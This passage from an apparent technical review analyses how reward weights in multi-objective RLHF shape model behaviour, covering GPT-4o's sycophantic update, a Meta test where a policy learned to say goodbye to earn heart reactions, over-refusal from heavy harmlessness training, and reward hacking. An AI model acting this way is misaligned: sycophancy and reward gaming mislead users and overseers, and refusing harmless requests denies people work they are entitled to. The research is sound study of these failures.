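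OpenAI's checks before the launch gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. Offline tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. In trials with users, OpenAI normally looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward signal also came from those ratings, so they could hardly serve as a held-out evaluator for it.

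The published account is not enough to prove that a badly chosen weight caused the model's behavior in this case, although people often cite it as proof. OpenAI gave no weights, didn't explain how it judged the primary signal's influence, and published no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. It also released several changes together and rolled them all back at once. The system prompt may also have contributed. A Georgetown Law brief quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. According to the brief, OpenAI applied heavier weights to user satisfaction, but OpenAI wrote only that it had added a signal and that it believed the primary one had lost influence.

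### A controlled test with user reactions

An experiment at Meta supplies some of the missing comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a response a Love reaction, which is a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this prediction. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, both scored by learned reward models.

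| Weight on Love | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The Love results come from a live test with at least a million prompts per version. Reactions were rare, at about 0.1% of messages, so the 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness figures are reward model scores, not users' judgments.

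Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both trained versions. The Love model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Han and colleagues left this bias in and relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

At a weight of 0.3, the policy began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, but their responses hardly changed in length.

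Meta's experiment provides much stronger evidence than the GPT-4o account does that a modest extra weight can change a deployed assistant's personality and lower other scores. It doesn't show that GPT-4o failed in the same way. Each reward had its own prompts, so the policy never received the sum of all three scores for a single response, and the researchers didn't report any measure of sycophancy.

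*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports sycophancy scores, on a scale from 0 to 6, for policies from 40 GRPO runs that each emphasised or suppressed a single value. A neutral run scored 2.61. After 1,000 steps, 19 of the 20 policies trained to emphasise a value scored higher, and all 20 trained to suppress one scored lower. However, 38 of the 40 uncertainty intervals overlapped the neutral run's, so the consistent direction is more convincing than the result for any particular value.

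### Too much weight on harmlessness

Early work at Anthropic ran into the opposite problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the reward model's comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

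Refusing is easy to learn because a policy only has to recognise a risky prompt and give a stock reply, while being helpful requires a different answer every time. The labels made the problem worse because annotators had picked the more harmful of two responses, which taught the reward model what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem by changing the balance without an explicit weight.

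Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model that followed written principles. It trained a single reward model on these labels and human helpfulness labels. The resulting policies were almost never evasive, but too much training made them harsh or formulaic, apparently because it pushed the harmlessness score past the point where it was a good proxy for harmlessness. The overtrained policies answered most hostile prompts with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", even when the question was whether terrorist attacks can be justified.

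Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and also moved the AI's labels closer to 50%. When the labelling model reasoned step by step, its stated probabilities were close to 0% or 100% for every choice, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 points, and a 60% preference to a gap of only 0.4. The limit therefore probably lowered the effective weight of harmlessness too, although they introduced it to make the labels more robust.

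Neither paper varied a weight while holding everything else fixed, so they are better evidence of what excessive harmlessness training looks like than of the point at which it becomes excessive.

### Over-refusal in later models

Researchers now call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. They often measure it with XSTest, which pairs safe prompts that sound dangerous with prompts that are unsafe. In an extreme case, Tanwar and Atanasova trained small reward models only on harmlessness comparisons. The reward models learned to prefer refusals almost regardless of the request, choosing correctly on 98.67% of the pairs where the right response was to refuse but only 5.76% of those where it was to answer.

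More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and used other language models to judge the responses. The table shows some of its results on OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
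| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.03. If every developer had faced the same trade-off and differed only in the weight they chose, models that refused more harmless prompts would have answered fewer harmful ones. Differences in data and training methods evidently matter a great deal. But the audit compares finished models from different developers, so it can't show what changing the weight would do to any one of them. Airavata could probably improve on both measures at once, while a model like Qwen-2.5-7B has much less room to do so.

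Over-refusal can also arise when every training label is correct. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written responses and there is no reward. Training on harmful prompts shifts the model's parameters in a few consistent directions that make refusal more likely. Harmless prompts with risky wording look increasingly similar to harmful ones in the model's later layers, and the same parameter changes tend to make the model more likely to refuse them too.

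A developer could weaken those pushes by giving harmful prompts less weight, but Chen and colleagues warn that the model might then stop refusing requests it should refuse. They left training on harmful prompts unchanged. For harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they removed the part of each update that lay along the main refusal directions. They also added a second training objective that keeps the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt separate. Compared with the next-best method, this improved over-refusal results by up to 14.03% and safety results by up to 1.20%.

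## What have experiments that varied the weight found?

To learn directly what a weight does, researchers train the same policy several times, changing only the weight, and compare the results. This is called a sweep. Published sweeps are small because each weight needs its own training run. Most appear in papers that promote another method and use the fixed weights as a baseline.

Only a few of these experiments are described in enough detail to interpret. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on learned helpfulness and harmlessness scores. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared two settings for a safety penalty. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* includes a sweep of the weight at a constant KL divergence. Liu and colleagues varied the weight on a length check in mathematics. None of these papers reports repeated runs for the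 comparison.

| Sweep | Policy | Components | Weights | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | two learned scores | ν = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 | GPT-4 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | learned helpfulness score, safety classifier | multiplier of 3–10 or 30 | the training scores |
| *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* | Alpaca-7B, Mistral 7B | two learned scores | a range of w | larger reward models |
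| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-7B | two rule checks | ν = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | the same checks on test problems |

### Learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

Dai and colleagues trained on R − ν·C, the helpfulness score minus the weighted cost. Their cost model learned from safe-or-unsafe labels as well as comparisons. The table converts ν to w, the equivalent weight on helpfulness.

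| ν | w | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.67 | helpfulness gained at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1, 2 | 0.50, 0.33 | more balanced, but worse than the adaptive method |
| 5, 10, 100 | 0.17, 0.09, 0.01 | harmlessness gained at the expense of helpfulness |

These outcomes are win rates from GPT-4's comparisons of each trained policy's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B, judged separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues describe the extreme weights as over-optimising one objective, but moving along a Pareto front would produce the same pattern even if both scores were perfectly accurate.

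A win rate also doesn't measure the size of an improvement. A policy that is slightly safer than Alpaca-7B on every prompt gets the same 100% win rate as one that is much safer.

The harmlessness win rate partly measures helpfulness. For that comparison, GPT-4 was told to favour the response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and to look for more help from responses that were already safe. A policy trained at ν = 100 that gives bare refusals could therefore have a lower harmlessness win rate.

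The comparison with the adaptive method, which changes the multiplier during training, may also be uneven. The adaptive method divides the combined objective by one plus the multiplier, so the KL penalty stays in proportion to the reward. If the fixed-weight runs lacked this step, the penalty was about 100 times weaker relative to the reward at ν = 100 than at ν = 0.01.

Pandit and colleagues kept a learned helpfulness score but replaced the learned cost with a classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe. They trained the classifier on 2,500 labelled examples instead of comparisons. The penalty applies only while the average cost in a batch is above a limit, and a multiplier sets the size of the penalty.

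When the multiplier varied between 3 and 10 during training, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safeguards) fell below the safety threshold of 0.5, but many others stayed above it. With the multiplier fixed at 30, every response was on the safe side of the threshold, but many useful ones dropped to low helpfulness scores. The main experiment used a multiplier of 20, and the classifier rated 106 of 120 jailbreak responses safe.

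The weight appears to have a strong effect, but the two settings differ in both the size of the multiplier and whether it changed during training, so we can't tell which mattered more. The multipliers also can't be compared with Dai and colleagues' values of ν, because a multiplier of 30 on a cost between 0 and 1 subtracts at most 30 points, while a cost learned from comparisons has no fixed upper limit.

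The constant-KL sweep avoids one of these problems. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B for 1,000 steps on weighted averages of scores from two 4-billion-parameter reward models. After each step, a controller adjusted β by up to 2%, raising it if the KL divergence was above 0.1 nats and lowering it if the divergence was below. Reward models based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

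Among the policies trained on the plain weighted average, a higher score on one component came with a lower score on the other. The paper's method, which trains a policy to offer varied responses for later selection, did no better than these policies when each policy gave one response. It did better when each policy gave four responses and a reward model picked the best. Results with Mistral 7B were similar. The ranking of policies in a sweep can therefore depend on how the developer will use them.

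A divergence of 0.1 nats is also small. If a policy starts with two equally likely responses, it can raise the probability of one to only about 72%. The sweep therefore covers policies that stay close to the reference model, and the trade-off could look different further from it.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) covers more weights, but uses one model that accepts a weight at the time of use rather than a separate training run for each. The researchers measured helpfulness and harmlessness with the learned Beaver scores from the Safe RLHF project. Across eleven weight settings on a 9-billion-parameter model, raising the weight on helpfulness lowered the average helpfulness score once, and raising the weight on harmlessness never lowered the average harmlessness score. For ten of the eleven settings, no other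 setting was better on both scores.

With a simpler method that puts the weight in the prompt, helpfulness moved the wrong way three times as the weight changed, and harmlessness did so twice. Only five settings were undominated. The training method, as well as the components, therefore affects how smoothly a policy's behavior changes with the weight.

### Rule checks for correctness and length

Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They began with equal weights and trained three reasoning models for 500 steps on competition mathematics, with 16 responses per problem.

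As described earlier, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to control the length of its responses within about 100 steps while its correctness dipped. Under GDPO, correctness recovered and kept rising. Under GRPO, it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps, as the longest responses in each batch got longer. Lu and colleagues likewise found that conciseness improved quickly, while accuracy needed continued training.

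Equal weights reduced accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, for all three models:

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |

Accuracy fell mainly on the benchmark where the untrained models most often wrote more than 4,000 tokens. On the other four benchmarks, it mostly held steady or rose.

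Liu and colleagues then kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model. The next table gives the AIME results, where "too long" means over 4,000 tokens.

| Length weight | GRPO: too long | GRPO: correct | GDPO: too long | GDPO: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 0.8% | 53.8% |
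| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 3.9% | 54.7% |

Halving the length weight barely changed how often answers ran too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Even that effect was small compared with that of including a length reward at all, since 85.6% of the untrained model's answers were too long. Accuracy changed more steadily under GRPO, rising 3.1 points as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. But the average over all five benchmarks showed no clear trend (68.3%, 67.8%, 68.7% and 68.8%).

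Liu and colleagues attribute the flat stretch to a difference in difficulty, with the model maximising the easier reward almost regardless of its weight. Another possible reason is the structure of the reward. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p if it stays within the length limit and q if it writes more. With a length weight of ν, a short attempt receives an average reward of p + ν and a long one receives q. Writing more therefore increases the average reward only if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than ν.

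At ν = 0.5, a longer answer would have to raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points, which is probably possible on few problems. At ν = 0.25, a gain of just over 25 points is enough. The weight could therefore have little effect over much of its range even if both components were equally easy to learn.

GDPO's normalisation also keeps the influence of length high. If one response in 16 is overlong, its normalised length reward is −3.9, the same as for the lone format failure in the earlier example. A weight of 0.25 reduces this to −0.97, which is still about as large as the penalty for a wrong answer when half the group is correct.

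Liu and colleagues repeated the sweep with a length reward that only correct answers could earn. As they cut its weight from 1 to 0.25 under GRPO, the share of AIME answers that were too long rose with each cut, from 29.2% to 51.2%. Under GDPO the share rose from 12.3% to 32.8%, and almost all of the increase came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

With this reward, a short attempt earns p·(1 + ν) on average. If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time with a short answer and 50% with a long one, the long answer earns more on average when ν is below 0.67. Under the original reward, it earns more only when ν is below 0.2. So the same four weights can have a small or large effect depending on what the second component rewards.

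*AceGRPO* (2026) rewards both the quality of a solution to a machine-learning engineering task and its improvement over the current solution. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, changing only the weight on improvement. On a benchmark of such tasks, training with a weight of 0.3 gave better results than training with 0.6, which gave slightly better results than no training. This comparison gives little idea of how quickly performance falls as the weight moves away from its best value.

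*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses an exact calculation for a small model of GRPO instead of training runs. Each response could earn a main reward, an auxiliary reward with a smaller weight, or neither. No single small weight on the auxiliary reward was safe in every condition the researchers considered.

One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the auxiliary weight in groups where no response earns the main reward. If 5% of responses earn the main reward, about 66% of groups of eight will have no response that does.

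### Do covariance and β explain the results?

For the additive form, the sensitivity formula implies that an ideal policy's average r2 rises with ν at a rate equal to the variance of r2 divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so raising ν should never lower the average r2 on the training prompts. If it does, likely explanations are incomplete training, a change that GRPO or GDPO made to the effective objective, or chance.

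In Liu and colleagues' sweep, the share of AIME answers that were too long fell slightly when the length weight dropped from 0.75 to 0.5, the opposite of the prediction. Each policy answered the test's 30 problems 16 times each. Under GDPO, the fall from 1.5% to 0.8% is a difference of about three answers out of 480, which chance could easily explain.

With the weighted average, raising w can lower r1, as shown earlier, but it never lowers the gap r1 − r2 in an ideal policy. The steerable model's one reversal in helpfulness could therefore be genuine if harmlessness fell by more at the same step.

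The formula predicts a flat result when a component hardly varies. In an experiment by Lu and Jiang, a toxicity classifier gave responses an average harmlessness score of 0.999 before training, so no weight could have raised it much. Because the classifier detects toxic language, a polite answer to a dangerous request could also score well. A flat result may therefore mean that the component does not measure the behaviour the developer cares about.

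The length score in mathematics also loses its variance during training. Once only 1% of responses exceed the limit, about 85% of groups of 16 have no responses over it, so length has no influence in those groups. The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the flat stretch, because its coefficient was only 0.0005. With so small a coefficient, an ideal policy would almost always choose the kind of answer that had the higher average reward, so the weight would matter only where it changed that choice.

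Alpaca-7B, at the other extreme, often gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompt, and human annotators judged 53.08% of its responses on the evaluation prompts harmful. Training therefore had plenty of variation to work with. The large changes that Dai and colleagues found between low and high ν match the formula in direction, but calculating the expected size would require the covariance of the two scores for each prompt.

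Reactions rose more gradually in Meta's test of Love reactions. Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in reactions and quadrupled the loss in the helpfulness score. This is weak evidence for a linear relationship, because the test used only two nonzero weights and the gain at the lower weight had a wide interval, but it suggests that reactions didn't jump suddenly between weights of 0 and 0.3.

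These sweeps barely test the predicted effect of β. Zhou and colleagues varied both the weight and β, but they used the results to compare methods, not to measure how quickly behaviour changed with the weight. In the constant-KL sweep, β changed with the weight by design.

### Weaknesses in the sweeps

Testing only a few widely spaced weights can make a gradual change look like a jump. In the earlier example with two responses that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ideal policy at β = 0.1 gives the first response 97% of the time at w = 0.67, 50% at w = 0.5 and 3% at w = 0.33. These are three neighbouring weights of the seven in Dai and colleagues' sweep. In this example, the seven weights would produce one intermediate policy and six close to an extreme, with no measurements in between.

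Without repeated runs, it is also hard to tell which differences are real. In Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs, average accuracy over the five benchmarks was almost a point lower at a length weight of 0.75 than at 0.5, and half a point lower than at 1. Nothing in the reward explains why 0.75 would be the worst choice, so differences of about a point may be noise. This matters because overall quality should change very little near the best weight.

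The choice of model to judge safety can change the results of a weight sweep as much as the weight does. Pandit and colleagues scored 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy with two cost models. Their own classifier rated 786 safe, while the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 safe. Human reviewers agreed with 714 of the classifier's 786 safe ratings, so the Safe RLHF model was evidently far too strict on these prompts. Yet Dai and colleagues had found that their first cost model judged safety with 95.62% accuracy on their own test data.

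Evaluating a policy with its training score is even riskier, because a policy that has learned to exploit the score will look successful. Pandit and colleagues' comparison of multipliers has this weakness, although they used human reviewers for their main results. The larger reward models in the constant-KL sweep are a better check. They may reveal errors specific to the small models, but they probably share mistakes that come from the annotators. The problem is milder in mathematics, where checking the final answer measures most of what the developer wants.

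Unequal KL divergence can distort the shape of the trade-off. If the two components are uncorrelated and have equal spread, and training moves the policy only slightly, the gain on each component is its covariance with the combined reward, divided by β. The table shows each gain as a share of the gain from training on that component alone.

| w | Fixed β: gain on r1 | Fixed β: gain on r2 | Equal KL: gain on r1 | Equal KL: gain on r2 |
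|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 95% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 75% | 32% | 95% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With β fixed, equal weights appear to lose half of each gain. Much of that loss occurs because the policy has moved less. At equal KL divergence, the same weights keep 71% of each gain. The additive form makes the combination look better than it is, because at ν = 1 and the same β it achieves 100% of both gains but with twice the KL divergence of training on one component.

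## Does adjusting the weight during training work better than fixing it?

A component's influence changes as the policy learns, so a weight that suits step 10 may be wrong by step 300. Adaptive methods change the weight during training. With some, the developer sets a target, such as a limit on average harmfulness, and the method raises or lowers the weight until the policy meets it. Others use no target and set the weight from signals such as each component's gradient, the direction in parameter space that would raise that component fastest.

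### A cost limit in place of a weight

Safe RLHF belongs to the first kind. The developer chooses a limit on the average cost, and a Lagrange multiplier λ replaces the fixed weight ν in R − ν·C.

A limit only makes sense if the score has a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the cost model's loss that uses their safe-or-unsafe labels to push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. A cost of 0 then corresponds to a 50% chance that the response is unsafe, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

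Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response for helpfulness (R), and the cost model scores it for harmfulness (C).
3. The algorithm updates a moving average of the cost and subtracts the limit. The result, J, is positive while the policy is over the limit.
4. It updates the multiplier: ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α·λ·J, where α is a step size.
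5. It updates the policy to raise (R − λ·C) / (1 + λ), with the usual KL penalty.

The objective in step 5 is a weighted average of R and −C, where the weight on helpfulness is w = 1/(1 + λ). The table shows how the multiplier λ changes under the settings from the second training round (α = 0.04, a starting λ of 0.5 and a limit of −3). The average costs are invented.

| Update | Average cost | J | λ afterwards | Weight on helpfulness |
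|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 6 | −6 | −3 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. It is therefore at its highest when the cost reaches the limit, and it pushes the cost below the limit before it comes back down. If the policy responds slowly, the multiplier and the cost can keep oscillating.

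A very small multiplier also takes a long time to recover, because step 4 scales each change by λ. If J stayed at 5, λ would take about 90 updates to rise from 0.05 to 0.5, but only 11 more to pass 5.

If the multiplier settles, a fixed weight would have produced the same ideal policy. A multiplier of 0.6, for example, corresponds to w = 0.625. An adaptive method saves the developer from having to find that weight, which depends on β and on the scale of the scores. In the earlier example, where two responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a developer who wants r2 to average at least 0.3 needs w = 0.542 at β = 0.1. Halving β at the same weight would lower the average r2 to 0.16, while an adaptive method would move w to 0.521 and keep the average at 0.3.

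After Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds, human annotators judged 2.45% of its responses harmful, down from more than half. The annotators also rated the final policy much more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The direct comparison, in which the adaptive method beat moderate fixed weights, is better evidence on this question, despite the possible mismatch in KL penalties.

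### What an average limit allows

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. A limit on the average allows bad responses if good ones offset them. If 90% of responses cost −5 and 10% cost +10, the average is −3.5. That meets a limit of −3, although one response in ten is almost certainly harmful.

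In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Safe RLHF to a Mistral-7B model, using the reward and cost models from the original Safe RLHF project. The average helpfulness score rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but harmlessness (the cost with its sign reversed) rose only from 1.78 to 1.83, and the share of harmless responses fell from 69.24% to 68.35%. Li and colleagues suspect that the weight on harmlessness fell quickly during training because the starting model was already close to meeting the cost limit.

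The numbers fit that explanation, since an average cost of −1.78 would meet a limit of zero even though almost a third of the responses were on the harmful side. A limit of −3 would probably have kept the multiplier from falling. The algorithm may have met its threshold, but the threshold was too lenient for this model.

### Holding each component at its proxy point

A target can also protect against over-optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues set targets for METEOR and intent at the proxy points estimated from earlier runs, then tried four ways of training GPT-2 towards them.

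| Main objective | Condition on the two scores | Weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay close to the reference model | at least the proxy point | adaptive | high evaluation, but intent drifted past its proxy point |
| stay close to the reference model | exactly the proxy point | adaptive | highest evaluation at the end, by a small margin |
| maximise the weighted sum | at most the proxy point | adaptive | lower evaluation and unstable training |
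| minimise the squared distance from the proxy points | none | fixed | lower evaluation |

In the first two versions, the policy reaches its targets while staying as close as possible to the reference model. When the condition is an exact value, a multiplier can turn negative, so training lowers a score that goes too high.

Moskovitz and colleagues needed several adjustments to make the multipliers work properly. They limited the values to between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for exact targets. They also reduced the optimiser's momentum, which had kept multipliers high after the policy met a condition. They used observed rewards to check whether a condition was met, because the network that predicts future rewards was too inaccurate early in training.

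The instability can arise even under favourable assumptions. Alternating updates to a policy and its multipliers then bring the average over training to the solution, but the last policy, which a developer would normally deploy, may still oscillate around it.

The two versions that stay close to the reference model did better than fixed weights on the held-out evaluator, over five runs per method. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the fixed weights were the best settings from ten preliminary runs and finding the proxy points also took ten runs. The version with exact targets was also more stable than fixed weights in the longer runs described earlier.

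Some of this advantage may come from knowing the proxy points rather than from changing the weights. The squared-distance version used the same proxy points with fixed weights and did worse, which suggests that changing the weights also helped. It isn't a perfect control, since its main objective was also different.

The targets have to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower, because the policy met the easy targets and then moved back towards the reference model. With targets 10% too high, training put too little emphasis on closeness to the reference model and pushed both component scores beyond their useful range. The developer therefore has to choose two targets instead of a weight, and finding good ones requires a held-out evaluator.

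Moskovitz and colleagues also shortened that search by adjusting the thresholds within a single run, using Nelder-Mead, a search method that compares a few candidate points and repeatedly moves away from the worst. The run took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. The method performed well, though the range of achievable thresholds was small enough that the search may have started near a good pair. In one run, it settled on a local optimum.

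### Weights that follow progress

Without a target, the weights have to be set using information from training. Lu and colleagues proposed two methods for this, which they called dynamic reward weighting, and tested them mainly on mathematics with rule-based checks for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

The first method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor that depends on whether the latest policy extends the Pareto front. With two components, the measure of progress is the area that the policy adds below the front:

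factor = 0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(added area)

Suppose earlier policies had average rewards of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). A new policy at (0.5, 0.5) adds an area of 0.09, so its factor is 0.63. A policy that adds no area gets a factor of 0.5.

This changes the size of the reward without changing the balance between its components. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor, so with the standard formula the method should have no effect on the advantages. The differences from fixed weights in the GRPO results look like noise around zero. Accuracy was 1.8 points higher for one set of starting weights, 0.7 lower for another and 0.3 higher for the third.

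The second method does change the balance. After each batch, it multiplies a component's weight by

exp(η · (the component's gradient · the sum of all gradients) / μ)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here η is a learning rate, and μ limits how fast the weights move. The idea is to favour components that still have a lot to learn and whose improvement also helps the others. With only two components, however, the second consideration cancels out when the weights are rescaled:

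new (w1/w2) = old (w1/w2) × exp(η · (|g1|² − |g2|²) / μ)

The terms |g1| and |g2| are the lengths of the two gradients, so weight moves towards the component with the longer gradient. If the lengths are 2 and 1 and η/μ is 0.1, equal weights become 57% and 43% after one update.

A large gradient is a questionable sign that a component needs more weight. The gradient of a pass-or-fail check tends to be largest when about half the responses pass and small when 1% or 99% do. The rule therefore reduces the weight of a component the policy has mastered, but also of one it still rarely satisfies. The arbitrary scales of the rewards also affect the weights, because multiplying r1 by 10 multiplies |g1|² by 100.

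In the main experiment, which used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and the weight on accuracy rose by most of that amount.

The table gives average accuracy and response length for the undominated checkpoints of each run. REINFORCE is a simple algorithm related to GRPO. The last column comes from Lu and colleagues' tests of their first method. Those tests used the same model and problems but a different learning-rate schedule.

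| Training method | Gradient-based weights | Equal fixed weights | Equal fixed weights, other schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 650 tokens | 83.0%, 861 tokens | 83.2%, 687 tokens |
| REINFORCE | 80.2%, 1,202 tokens | 76.0%, 1,336 tokens | 79.8%, 872 tokens |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 701 tokens | 82.0%, 847 tokens | 82.0%, 720 tokens |

Under matched settings, gradient-based weights shortened responses by 10% to 25% without losing accuracy. They also reached the Pareto front about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70. But equal fixed weights with the other learning-rate schedule did almost as well in two cases, and with REINFORCE they produced much shorter responses for nearly the same accuracy. The learning-rate schedule and related settings seem to have mattered at least as much as the gradient-based weights.

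Lu and colleagues also found limited gains for Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Shortening those models' responses consistently cost accuracy, and no reweighting removed the conflict.

### Combining gradients instead of rewards

Li and colleagues proposed Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), which computes a separate gradient for each component and combines them. It builds on the Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA). Among all weighted averages of the gradients, MGDA picks the shortest. A small step in that direction raises every component by the same amount, unless no direction improves them all. The drawback is that the component with the shortest gradient gets most of the weight, even if its gradient is short because there is little left to gain.

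GAPO first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, which Li and colleagues set to 1 or 2. The table gives an example with two gradients at right angles, of length 1 for r1 and 3 for r2.

| Method | Weight on r1's gradient | Improvement in r1 : r2 |
|---|---|---|
| equal fixed weights | 50% | 1 : 9 |
| MGDA | 90% | 1 : 1 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 75% | 1 : 3 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 50% | 1 : 9 |

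With two components and p = 1, GAPO always rescales both gradients to the same length and averages them. Compared with equal fixed weights, this gives more weight to the component with the shorter gradient, whereas dynamic reward weighting gives more to the one with the longer gradient. Both papers describe their method as directing effort to underdeveloped objectives, so it is far from settled whether a component with a longer gradient should get more weight or less.

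GAPO is most useful when the gradients conflict. If the two gradients above were opposed enough, equal fixed weights would lower r1, while GAPO would still raise both components.

On Mistral-7B, GAPO with p = 1 scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, and 83.82% of its responses were harmless. MGDA scored 7.34 and 5.94, with 79.64% of its responses harmless. These figures came from the same learned reward and cost models used in training, so they couldn't reveal over-optimisation. In a separate check, GPT-4o compared responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 adversarial ones and rated GAPO above Safe RLHF.

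The comparison with fixed weights was closer. Neither plain GAPO nor the gradient-based version of dynamic reward weighting lets a developer set lasting priorities, so the gradients can shift the weights even if the developer wants harmlessness to count for more. Li and colleagues therefore added a version that scales the gradients to equal length and then applies a chosen weight. It mostly beat fixed reward weights when the developer's preference was nearly balanced (a helpfulness weight of 0.4 or 0.6), but did slightly worse when the preference strongly favored one goal (0.2 and 0.8).

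### Nine algorithms on the same tasks

Lu and Jiang ran the broadest comparison, testing a new algorithm of their own against nine existing ones, including equal fixed weights, Lagrange multipliers, dynamic reward weighting and MGDA. All the rewards were rule checks except one, a toxicity classifier, so the comparison included no learned preference scores.

The main test used three small models trained on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A run counted as showing interference if one component fell from its peak while another improved, and the drop exceeded both the measurement noise and 15% of the component's range.

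Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the component that fell. Eighteen of those runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. On the Qwen3 model, only fixed weights caused interference, with accuracy ending 0.20 below its peak. This apparent advantage of adaptive weights disappeared when Lu and Jiang switched from REINFORCE to GRPO. Fixed weights then caused no interference on Qwen3, while nearly every algorithm still caused it on the Qwen2.5 models.

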